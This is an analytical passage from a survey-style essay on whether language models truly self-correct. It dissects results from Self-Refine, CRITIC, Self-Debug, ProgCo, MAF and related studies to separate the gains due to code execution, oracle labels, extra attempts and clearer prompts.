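Even so, the corrector more than doubled GPT-Neo's score without using labels at test time, and both the draft and the corrected answer were programs. This is good evidence that a revision step can add something beyond code execution, but not evidence for self-refinement as Madaan and colleagues use the term, because the corrector was trained on many labelled attempts at the same kind of problem. Self-Refine has the advantage of not needing that training, though the 9.8 points don't measure this advantage.

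Madaan and colleagues also preferred their method because the model writes explicit feedback before revising. Welleck and colleagues had tried something similar on easier arithmetic problems, where feedback from GPT-3 raised the corrected score from 74.3 to 81.8 per cent. But they had shown GPT-3 a correct solution, and they warned that the solution could leak into its feedback. They presented the result only as a sign that such feedback was feasible.

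Welleck and colleagues also pointed out that the corrected GPT-Neo, which wrote programs, scored 21.3 per cent, higher than larger models trained on the original worded solutions, such as the 6-billion-parameter model of Cobbe and colleagues at 20.0 per cent. They italicised those models' scores to show that the models hadn't written programs. A fairer comparison was with a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo that did write programs, which scored 18.8 per cent, or 19.5 with an improved training method. The corrected model beat those scores by 2.5 and 1.8 points, smaller margins than its 12.7-point gain over its own drafts.

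### Programs relabelled as chain of thought

In *The ART of LLM Refinement*, Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) trained one model to decide when an answer needed refining and another to choose between the draft and the revision. A table in the paper compares their GSM8K results with those of earlier work, including Self-Refine, and labels each system's method for producing a first answer as either chain of thought or breaking the problem into smaller questions. It lists Self-Refine's drafts as chain of thought, although they were Python programs.

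For GPT-4, the table contains three supposed chain-of-thought baselines: 91.45 per cent from an earlier study, 91.88 from the new experiments and 92.90 from Self-Refine. An interpreter did the arithmetic for the 92.90, but a reader would probably attribute the higher score to a better prompt or a newer version of GPT-4. Self-Refine gained only 0.2 points over its own drafts, finishing at 93.10 per cent, but someone who compared that final score with the new baseline of 91.88 might see a gain of 1.2 points.

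The ChatGPT scores differ in the opposite direction. Shridhar and colleagues got 77.71 per cent from ChatGPT with a real chain of thought, about three points more than Self-Refine got with programs. Programs don't score higher than reasoning in words in every comparison between studies, since the prompt and the version of the model can matter more. Correcting the label would show readers that the two baselines differ in more than the prompt, but not how many points the interpreter added.

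The table also gives Self-Refine's ChatGPT baseline as 74.58 per cent, but Madaan and colleagues reported 74.8. The lower baseline raises the apparent gain from refinement from 0.2 points to 0.42. It looks like a copying error rather than a more precise figure, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives 74.58 per cent.

None of this undermines Shridhar and colleagues' conclusion that self-refinement didn't reliably improve a model's first answers. They based it on their own experiments as well as the copied scores, and Self-Refine's small gains are consistent with it. Their comparison of final scores, however, can't show which way of refining was better. They reported that GPT-4 with their method reached 93.72 per cent after refinement, ahead of Self-Refine's 93.10, but their system had answered in words and used a decision model trained on GSM8K, while Self-Refine had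 used an interpreter and no training.

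## When the feedback comes from running code

In Self-Refine's main mathematics experiments, an interpreter computed the answers, but the model never saw its output. In several other methods from 2023, the interpreter both computes the answers and provides feedback that the model sees before revising. An experimenter can remove either use of the interpreter and keep the other, so a result "without the tool" may still depend on code execution.

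### What runs, what the model sees and what stops the loop

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models check their answers with a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. On a mathematics problem, the model drafts a program in the style of Program of Thoughts. The harness runs the program and adds the error message or the value of the answer to the next prompt, along with a question about what is wrong with the code. The model then writes a critique and a new program.

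One of their examples compares two party venues. The first charges a flat $200 plus $5 a guest for food, and the second charges $25 a guest with food included. The problem is to find how many guests make the costs equal. The draft program crashed with a type error. Given the error message, the model wrote a program that ran and returned 6.67. It then wrote that the number of guests must be whole, and its next program divided 200 by 25 − 5 and returned 10, the right answer. Running the code produced both the error message and the implausible number that prompted the revisions.

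Self-Debug, by Xinyun Chen and three co-authors, applies the same idea to programming tasks. Many of these tasks come with unit tests, which check that a program returns the right output for a given input. The harness runs the draft against the tests and shows the model what failed. In some versions, the model also explains its code before revising it.

Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, has the model write its own tests and adds the model's reflection on any failure to the prompt for the next attempt.

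| Method | What runs before the revision | What the model sees | What stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC on mathematics | The draft program | The error message or the computed answer | The same result in two consecutive revisions, or four rounds |
| Self-Debug with unit tests | The program and the task's tests | Test results and error messages | The program passes, or the rounds run out |
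| Reflexion on code | The program and the model's own tests | Test results and its own reflection | The program passes, or the attempts run out |

A test that the user supplies with a programming task is legitimate information for the model, but a test that only the grader should have is a form of oracle label. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests* (2025) objects that Reflexion uses the model's own tests for debugging but hidden tests to evaluate the code before repair. If the hidden tests decide which programs need repair, Reflexion's coding experiments belong in Kamoi and colleagues' oracle category rather than the fair-asymmetric one.

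### How CRITIC's gain divides up

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on GSM8K and on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables of data. Their main results for two OpenAI models, both since retired, were as follows:

| Condition | ChatGPT, GSM8K (%) | text-davinci-003, GSM8K (%) | ChatGPT, TabMWP (%) | text-davinci-003, TabMWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.9 | 16.6 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
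| Draft program, executed | 72.5 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| CRITIC without the tool | 77.0 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 84.9 |
| CRITIC | 78.2 | 72.2 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| CRITIC with oracle labels | 83.9 | 77.4 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

An appendix table repeats the GSM8K results, except that it lists ChatGPT's direct answers at 29.6 per cent instead of 27.9, and text-davinci-003 with CRITIC at 71.2 per cent instead of 72.2. The stated gain for text-davinci-003 changes to match, from 2.1 points to 1.1, so both tables are internally consistent and checking the arithmetic can't settle which is right.

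For ChatGPT on GSM8K, the distance from the direct answer to the complete system splits like this:

CRITIC − direct answer = (draft program − direct answer) + (CRITIC − draft program)

78.2 − 27.9 = (72.5 − 27.9) + (78.2 − 72.5)

50.3 = 44.6 + 5.7

Program-aided drafting accounts for 89 per cent of the gain from the first score to the last, or 88 per cent with the appendix's figure for direct answers. A reader who compared only those two scores would credit the critique with about nine times what it added.

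The 44.6 points can't be attributed to code execution alone either, because a direct answer includes no written reasoning. With a chain of thought, ChatGPT scored 77.71 per cent in Shridhar and colleagues' tests, only half a point below CRITIC. The two studies may have used different versions of ChatGPT, but the direct answer is clearly a poor baseline for measuring what an interpreter adds.

Refinement raised ChatGPT's score by 5.7 points over its drafts. When the critique had no information from the interpreter, the gain was still 4.5 points, or about four-fifths as large. On TabMWP, 12 of the 14 points gained remained without that information.

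These proportions vary across models and datasets. With text-davinci-003 on GSM8K, critiques lowered the score by 1.8 points without the tool and raised it by 2.1 (or 1.1) with it. On TabMWP, the same model gained 18.6 points by drafting a program instead of answering directly, and another 23.0 from refinement with CRITIC, more than half of the total gain. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, CRITIC lowered the model's score by 3.3 points with or without the tool.

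Text-davinci-003 gained 20.3 points on TabMWP without the tool, which is surprising because it did worse after the same treatment on the other two datasets. Better self-criticism is one possible explanation. Another is that the worked examples in the critique prompt may teach the model to write better programs for this kind of problem. The critique conditions also give the model more attempts than the draft condition.

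### What "without the tool" removed

The no-tool result would mean something different if nobody had run the revised programs. Gou and colleagues don't say outright that they ran them, but they very likely did, because their task is to write a program that gives the right answer when executed, and their no-tool condition removes only the interpreter's information from the critique.

The scores also suggest that the revised programs were run. In the test by Gao and colleagues described earlier, Codex scored only 23.2 per cent when it had to work out its program's answer itself. ChatGPT scored 77.0 per cent without the tool, compared with 72.5 per cent for its executed drafts, and that gain would be hard to explain if the revised programs hadn't run. "CRITIC without the tool" therefore still used an interpreter, and its score is not evidence of how well ChatGPT would refine answers in words.

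The interpreter may also have helped determine when revision stopped in this condition. CRITIC's stopping rule on mathematics compares the results of successive programs, and Gou and colleagues don't say whether they replaced it. The rule gives the model no information about its mistakes, but it affects which revision becomes the final answer.

Their error analysis helps explain why ChatGPT needed so little from the interpreter. They sorted the 363 wrong draft programs among the 1,319 GSM8K test problems by type of fault. The number of wrong drafts matches ChatGPT's draft score, and the number that CRITIC put right follows from their counts:

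| Fault in the draft program | Wrong drafts | Put right by CRITIC | Share put right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 281 | 75 | 26.7 |
| Unreasonable output, such as a negative number of pizza slices | 61 | 35 | 57.4 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 21 | 7 | 33.3 |
| All | 363 | 117 | 32.2 |

Only 7 of CRITIC's 117 repairs were to programs with a syntax or runtime error. A strange result may have helped the model with 35 more. The other 75, nearly two-thirds, were to programs with faulty reasoning but no obvious sign of it in the output. The model had to find those mistakes by rereading the question and the code, which it could also do without the interpreter's output. CRITIC also broke 41 correct programs, leaving a net gain of 76 problems, or about 5.8 points.

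However, a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model found its mistake. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, 20 per cent of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 per cent of the remaining students take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. The draft program subtracted both percentages from 100 and gave 55 per cent for hip-hop. The model judged the code correct in its critique, but then wrote a different program that returned the right answer, 60 per cent. Gou and colleagues list this as a failed verification, but the score counts it as a successful correction. A new draft written without the critique might also have been right, so testing the value of critiques requires a comparison with repeated sampling.

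With oracle labels, ChatGPT's gain on GSM8K doubled from 5.7 points to 11.4 points (about 150 problems). Just over half of the difference came from leaving alone the 41 correct programs that CRITIC broke without the labels. The rest presumably came from fixing more of the incorrect programs.

Gou and colleagues mark Codex's rise from 71.3 to 76.2 per cent with Self-Refine as an oracle result, which supports the earlier inference that the correct answers had guided it. They list Codex with Self-Refine at 26.7 per cent when the correct answers were not used, a fall of 44.6 points from 71.3, and attribute the figure to Madaan and colleagues. In the May version of Self-Refine, the scores of three other models barely changed without the correct answers. A fall as large as Codex's could come from revised programs that no longer ran or returned their answers in the wrong form, so it is weak evidence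 about Codex's judgement.

Removing the tool reduced the gains much more when the questions were about facts. On AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, ChatGPT's share of exactly matching answers rose from 51.8 to 62.0 per cent when it could search the web, but only to 55.2 without search. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, the score rose from 32.7 to 40.3 per cent with search and to 33.1 without it. A model can reread a word problem and notice a condition it missed, but rereading won't supply a fact it never learned. Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial for consistent self-improvement. ChatGPT's results on factual questions support this conclusion much better than its results in mathematics.

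### Self-Debug and Self-Refine on the same drafts

Programming benchmarks remove one source of confusion, because the grader has to run every program anyway. If both methods start from the same program, neither can benefit from a better draft. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), posted in August, used this design to compare one round of Self-Refine with one round of Self-Debug. It covered seven models and three Python benchmarks, which makes 21 combinations:

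| Method | Combinations with a gain | No change | Combinations with a loss | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | Gain of 9.57 points |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | Loss of 8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely damaged a correct program, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired and used more extra tokens. This is strong evidence against assuming that a critique improves code by default. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, another 2026 study, likewise found that Self-Refine didn't reliably improve programs on the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

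The comparison doesn't isolate the value of execution feedback, because tests can both show the model what went wrong and identify programs to leave alone. A method that revises only the programs that fail would break few correct ones even if its feedback were useless. Self-Refine has to rely on the model's judgement for both. A factorial design could separate these effects by using test results to choose which programs to revise while hiding the test output from the model.

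Execution feedback also didn't guarantee a repair. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* found that it helped only when a model acted on the failures and produced an effective revision. The problem being solved may matter even more. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined repair loops with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks, and found that whether a model recovered from a failed program depended overwhelmingly on the task. A benchmark's average gain may therefore depend heavily on which problems it contains.

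### A checking program without an interpreter

A method can also use programs in its feedback without running them. In *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a checking program from the question alone, so that its first answer doesn't influence the check. The model then acts as the interpreter, working through the program step by step in words.

For example, Kyle buys a book for $19.50 after a 25 per cent discount, and the problem is to find the original price. The checking program takes 25 per cent off the proposed answer and tests whether the result is $19.50, so $26 passes. If an answer fails, the model reconsiders it, compares any new answer with the old one and uses the differences to solve the problem again. It also revises the checking program, which may itself be wrong. The loop ends when an answer passes or the model reaches the limit on rounds.

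Because no interpreter runs the check, the program can call undefined functions. One program calls `is_structured_as_letter` to test a text. Python would stop with an error at that line, but the model can read the function's name and judge whether the text is a letter.

Three rounds of ProgCo raised GPT-3.5's score from 76.5 to 83.78 per cent on GSM8K, and from 36.2 to 44.2 per cent on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. GPT-4o gained much less, 0.68 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH. Self-Refine lowered both models' GSM8K scores by 0.15 points in the same tests. Song and colleagues graded answers extracted from the model's text, so an interpreter doesn't explain ProgCo's gains.

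They then let the model pass difficult calculations to a real Python interpreter during the check:

| Model and benchmark | Before refinement (%) | Simulated check (%) | Check with Python (%) | Added by Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 36.2 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 77.2 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5, IFEval | 58.23 | 62.0 | 64.14 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 82.99 | 87.8 | 91.31 | 3.51 |

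On MATH, Python added 2 correct answers out of 500 for GPT-3.5, compared with 40 from the simulated check. It helped more on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions. Some instructions set a word count or require certain keywords, and a program can count words more reliably than these models could. The 2.14-point gain for GPT-3.5 on IFEval may be too high, though, because it is measured against a ProgCo score of 62.0 per cent. The main results give ProgCo 63.03 per cent after three rounds, and Python would add only 1.11 points to that.

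ProgCo is therefore a better example of intrinsic self-correction than CRITIC without the tool, although the checking program isn't responsible for all of its gain. When Song and colleagues withheld the checker's feedback from GPT-3.5 as it reconsidered its answers, it still scored 81.35 per cent on GSM8K. About two-thirds of the gain remained because the checker still selected which answers to reconsider. Part of the gain may also come from extra computation, since a majority vote over ten ordinary answers matched ProgCo's five-round GSM8K score.

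### Which tools MAF calls

Other systems combine tool feedback with the model's own comments. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits feedback into modules that each look for one kind of error. Its list of the modules used contains only one tool, a Python interpreter that reports syntax errors in mathematics programs, although its overview diagram includes a calculator and its text mentions one for checking equations. Language models supply the other mathematics feedback, on variable names, redundant information, common sense and missing steps. The modules for logic and reading comprehension use no outside tools.

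The calculator is missing because the model answers mathematics problems with programs, which Nathani and colleagues describe as acting as a calculator. Their drafts and their Self-Refine baseline also use programs, so the comparison is fair for arithmetic. The syntax checker is a remaining difference between MAF and Self-Refine.

On 500 grade-school problems with irrelevant details added, ChatGPT scored 72.0 per cent with its drafts, 76.0 with Self-Refine and 77.8 with MAF. MAF's 1.8-point lead over Self-Refine amounts to nine problems. In the CRITIC experiment, 1.6 per cent of ChatGPT's draft programs had syntax or runtime errors. If a similar share failed here, repairs prompted by the interpreter could account for much of MAF's lead. On ordinary GSM8K problems, ChatGPT scored higher with Self-Refine (74.6 per cent) than with MAF (73.2).

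In an ablation on 100 problems, Nathani and colleagues removed each of the four language-model modules in turn. The score fell by nine points without the redundancy module and by six without the common-sense module, which suggests that comments from a language model did help, though 100 problems is a small sample. They did not remove the syntax checker, so the ablation doesn't show how much it contributed. Their reason was that program-aided answering needs an interpreter. It does need one to compute the answers, but they could have kept the interpreter and removed only the syntax feedback, much as Gou and colleagues did.

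MAF's largest improvements also required oracle labels. Nathani and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 20 per cent in mathematics, which matches GPT-3.5's rise from 76.2 to 91.4 per cent in a loop that stopped once the answer was correct. Without labels, the largest relative improvement on those problems was 8 per cent, for ChatGPT.

### Tool use and self-correction as separate claims

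It is still reasonable to use an interpreter. Gou and colleagues argue that people check facts with search engines and debug programs by running them, and that models which can't reliably judge their own work should do the same. Someone who needs a working program has no reason to prefer a model that isn't allowed to test it. An improvement from execution feedback is real if the model could use the same interpreter when writing its drafts and the tests didn't leak from the grader.

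A gain measured with code execution supports the claim that a model and an interpreter together can improve on a first draft. It doesn't show self-correction, in which the model finds and fixes the mistake by its own judgement. For ChatGPT on GSM8K, the 5.7-point gain with the interpreter is evidence that the two together can improve a draft, and the 4.5-point gain without it is the relevant evidence for self-correction. The results for text-davinci-003 support the claim about the model and interpreter together, but count against self-correction.

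Two papers from 2023 make compatible claims about self-correction, although their titles seem to contradict each other. According to CRITIC's subtitle, large language models can self-correct "with Tool-Interactive Critiquing", while according to Huang and colleagues' title, they cannot yet self-correct reasoning. Huang and colleagues were writing about models without outside feedback, so it was consistent for two of them, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, to have also worked on Self-Debug.

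Even when the model writes the tests, as in Reflexion, the interpreter determines whether the program passes, so the feedback isn't purely the model's own judgement. The model does choose what to test, and a badly chosen test can mislead it. But until the test runs, the model can only predict the outcome, and its prediction may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. In ProgCo, the model supplies both the check and the verdict, so success there is better evidence of how it might do with an essay or a legal argument, which no interpreter can run.

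## Other causes that travel with code execution

Giving the draft the same interpreter as the revision removes the difference in tools, but other differences often remain. A loop that acts on a program's output must judge that output somehow, and the harness may do this by checking it against the correct answer. The loop also calls the model several times, and the later prompts may contain clearer instructions than the first. Any of these can raise a score even if the model's criticism of its own work is useless, and each needs its own control.

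### Correct answers inside the loop

Once a program has returned a number, comparing it with the answer key takes one more line of code. Huang and colleagues measured how much this comparison can help. Their models answered GSM8K problems in words, reviewed their answers and answered again, for up to two rounds. Either the loop stopped once an answer matched the answer key, or the model decided whether to keep its answer.

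| Model | Draft (%) | Revised with labels (%) | One round without labels (%) | Two rounds without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | not tested | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points, or about 111 problems, with labels and lost 1.2 points without them. The other models answered only 200 problems each, so their smaller changes are less certain. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, lost half a point, or one problem, under a differently worded review prompt.

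Labels help even more on multiple-choice questions, because each rejection rules out an option. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent with labels and fell to 38.1 after one round without them. Suppose that the model had ignored its own feedback and, whenever the harness rejected an answer, picked at random from the options it hadn't tried. Two more picks would find the right answer half the time:

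1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

Random guessing would fix half of the 24.2 per cent of drafts that were wrong and bring the score to 87.9 per cent. It could therefore have produced 12.1 of the 13.9 percentage points gained.

The control is to keep labels out of the loop and let the model decide when to stop, though this doesn't match the number of calls between conditions. An experimenter who wants to study only the feedback can instead give both conditions the labels and let the baseline write fresh answers until one is right or its attempts run out. That comparison is fair, but neither score predicts how the system would do on questions without an answer key. Readers may have to search a paper to learn whether it used labels, because Huang and colleagues found that some papers mention this only in less prominent sections.

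### More attempts at the same question

A model that answers a question several times will sometimes get it right after first getting it wrong. The simplest way to exploit this is to take a majority vote over independent answers, also called self-consistency. This involves no criticism or revision, so it is a natural baseline for self-refinement when both use the same amount of compute.

Huang and colleagues used it to test multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on the full GSM8K test set:

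| Responses per question | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. Debate with nine responses scores 6.3 points higher than a single answer and half a point higher than a vote among three answers, but 5.2 points lower than a vote among nine. The original debate experiments used the vote among three as the baseline, which matched the number of model copies but not the number of responses.

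Responses vary in length, so matching the number of tokens is a stricter control than matching the number of responses. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that a method generated, including its critiques, and estimated how well a majority vote would do with the same number. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, the largest model scored 88.7 per cent with both Self-Refine and a single chain of thought, although Self-Refine generated 4.7 times as many tokens. The estimated score for a majority vote with as many tokens as Self-Refine was 92.3 per cent.

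None of the seven methods Mirzaei tested reliably beat voting in any of 36 comparisons, and voting reliably beat the method in ten. Only two of those ten results held after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are good evidence that small models waste tokens when they rewrite their answers, but they don't show that today's much stronger models do.

Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can still differ in how many tokens the model reads. A refinement loop sends earlier drafts and critiques back to the model, while voting sends only the question each time, so counting both generated and read tokens would make refinement look worse. The sampling settings can differ too. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly deterministic, but voting needs some randomness to produce different answers.

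### A checker that chooses among guesses

An interpreter can make extra attempts much more valuable. A majority vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, but if the harness can test each program, a single right program is enough. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five and makes nine attempts. If its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins a majority vote only about 2 per cent of the time. If the model instead writes programs, and the harness discards the half of the wrong ones that crash, the right answer wins about 15 per cent of the time, counting ties as failures. If the harness has tests that catch every wrong program, it finds a right one about 87 per cent of the time. The model has the same ability in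 all three cases and receives no feedback.

Adding tests to a refinement loop changes both what the model sees and which attempt the harness returns. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines sequential refinement with and without tests. Without them, the model sees only its previous attempt, and the harness returns the final attempt. When tests are available, the model also sees the test outcome, and the harness returns any attempt that passed.

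Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, separated these effects using graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A short program can check a colouring without knowing the answer in advance. They gave GPT-4 100 small graphs:

| How GPT-4 answered | Graphs coloured correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16 |
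| Up to 15 revisions, with GPT-4 as the checker | 1 |
| Up to 15 revisions, with a program as the checker | nearly 40 |
| 15 separate guesses, with a program picking out any correct one | 40 |

When GPT-4 checked its own work, it produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs but identified none of them as correct. It usually reported errors at connections that weren't in the graph, then changed the correct colouring into a wrong one. When a program checked the work, telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong worked about as well as listing every error. The gain from 16 to about 40 per cent thus came from having many guesses and a reliable way to choose among them.

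The pattern was less uniform when Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and a Python library evaluates the result. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. These are the percentages that GPT-4 solved out of 100 problems per task:

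| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 |
| Revision after GPT-4's own critique | 3 | 2 | 55 |
| Revision after "wrong" from a reliable checker | 36 | 38 | 60 |
| Revision after the checker describes the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 |
| 15 guesses, chosen by the checker | 28 | 40 | 68 |
| 15 guesses, chosen by majority vote | 6 | 14 | 42 |

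The last two rows show how much the checker matters. Fifteen guesses added almost nothing when a vote chose among them, but between 23 and 28 points when a reliable checker did. In Blocksworld, however, the feedback itself helped a great deal. Describing the first faulty step raised the score to 87 per cent, 19 points higher than using the checker to choose among guesses. In the Game of 24, fresh guesses also fell short of revision until the researchers allowed 25 of them, which scored 42 per cent. They justified the larger number by arguing that a prompt without a history of failed attempts takes less compute to process. Their conclusion that the content of feedback matters little fits the graph colouring results well, but clearly not the Blocksworld results.

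To control for selection, evaluators can use the same checker to choose among the same number of fresh guesses. This control leaves prompt length unmatched, and often temperature as well. It is also harder to apply to arithmetic word problems, because a perfect checker for GSM8K would need the answer key, which amounts to using oracle labels.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Programming tasks with unit tests allow a direct comparison between repair and fresh attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write several programs and ran them against the tests. If none passed, the model saw each program's error message, explained the fault and wrote one or more repairs. In the baseline, the model wrote new programs instead, and these were run against the same tests. Both conditions therefore had the same interpreter,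 checker and number of attempts.

With d drafts and r repairs of each, the budget is d + d × r programs. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges:

| How GPT-4 spent its budget | Programs, at most | Pass rate relative to the same number of new programs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 drafts, 1 repair of each | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 drafts, 10 repairs of each | 22 | 0.97 |

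A ratio of 1.05 is a modest gain. If new programs solved 50 per cent of the problems, repair would solve 52.5 per cent. Repair helped more when the model began with many different drafts, presumably because at least one was then likely to be close to working. Results also varied by model, and GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS at any budget.

The quality of the explanation limited repair more than access to the error message did. For 40 failing programs, the researchers replaced GPT-4's explanations with explanations by human programmers, who had seen the same error messages. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. In a manual review, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by the programmers. Good feedback can therefore improve repair beyond what the interpreter and extra attempts achieve, but GPT-4 often failed to produce it.

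A budget that counts only programs ignores the tokens used in explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a token budget and saw the same broad pattern, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time. Both conditions also used the full set of tests, including those that decided the final grade. This is fair to both, but it makes the scores a poor guide to performance on problems with hidden tests.

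In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, a newer comparison, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) kept the grading tests hidden. They tested Gemini 2.5 and smaller reasoning models on 167 programming problems. Independent solutions consistently beat the same number of successive revisions, even when the model saw the errors from running its code. At first, they applied a selection rule only to the independent solutions, keeping the one that passed the most visible and model-written tests. When they also applied it to the revisions, it recovered correct programs that later revisions had broken, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

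Gu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to a lack of variety. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted identical code in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts while the same test kept failing. The models they tested also reasoned for much less time when shown an earlier solution. So even with the number of solutions matched, revising used less computation, which may partly explain why it did worse.

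Independent attempts don't always beat attempts that build on feedback. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) had GPT-5 propose ways to improve the training of a small language model. A search that built on the results of earlier experiments beat the best of the same number of independent proposals. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on competition mathematics and allowed a second attempt after a checker had rejected the first. Independent attempts did slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets, the retries matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. Such results are better evidence for learning from feedback than a gain over a single draft, because the baseline had the same budget.

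### A better-instructed second prompt

Adding a tool usually means writing a new prompt, which may include instructions unrelated to the tool. If a revision prompt includes instructions to write a program, track units and return a single number, only the first concerns the interpreter. The model might have written a better first draft if it had been given the other two from the start.

Huang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a Self-Refine task that uses no code. The model has to write a passage containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts it includes. The original draft prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use them all, but the feedback prompt asked it to identify any that were missing. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and then added an instruction to the draft prompt to include "*ALL* of the above concepts":

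| Draft prompt | Draft (%) | After refinement (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| With the clearer instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The clearer instruction added 28.8 points in a single model call, more than three times what refinement had added in seven calls. Refining the better draft then made it worse. Refinement had raised the original score, but mostly because the feedback clarified the task.

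Other studies have the same weakness. Kamoi and colleagues report that some of Self-Refine's prompts for first drafts contained unsuitable instructions or worked examples with wrong labels, while its prompts for self-correction were appropriate. They also criticise studies that ask a model to remove harmful content from its answer without first asking it to avoid such content.

The control is to put every requirement of the task into the draft prompt and to spend as much effort on that prompt as on the later ones. The prompts still can't be identical, because the revision prompt has to include the draft and ask for changes. Refinement also still uses more calls, seven against one in this experiment. The extra calls ought to favour refinement, which makes the drop from 81.8 to 75.1 per cent more telling.

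### Separating revision from solving the problem again

Even with equally good instructions, a model that receives a draft may ignore it and solve the problem afresh. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, a paper from April 2026, designed an experiment to detect this. One model wrote a draft and a second model reviewed it, under four conditions:

- x₁: the first model answers the question directly.
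- x₂: the second model reviews and improves that answer.
- x₃: the second model answers the question directly, without seeing a draft.
- x₄: the second model gets the same review prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft that has the right format and no useful content.

For programming problems, the empty draft was a valid Python function that did nothing. If each symbol also stands for the score in that condition, the gain from revision splits into three parts:

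x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first bracket is the effect of having the second model solve the problem itself. The next is what Ning and colleagues call the scaffold effect, which comes from the review prompt and the format of the draft. The last is the effect of the draft's content. In these results, the second model is the stronger of the two:

| Benchmark and models | x₁: draft (%) | x₂: revision (%) | x₃: direct answer (%) | x₄: empty draft (%) |
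|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemini Flash Lite then GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini then Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini Flash Lite then GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini then Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, revision by Gemini Flash appears to have improved GPT-4o-mini's answers by 54 points. But Gemini Flash did slightly better without seeing those answers. The effect of the draft's content wasn't statistically significant for either pair, so most of the gain came from asking a better model.

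On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the gain for the same pair splits very differently:

78.1 − 28.5 = (43.1 − 28.5) + (86.0 − 43.1) + (78.1 − 86.0)

49.6 = 14.6 + 42.9 − 7.9

Gemini Flash did better starting from a draft function that did nothing than from GPT-4o-mini's attempted solution. Ning and colleagues suggest that a weak draft ties the reviewer to bad design choices, while an empty one prompts it to write a complete program that handles input and output correctly. They ruled out the possibility that the empty draft helped by revealing the required function name, because removing the name lowered the score by less than a point.

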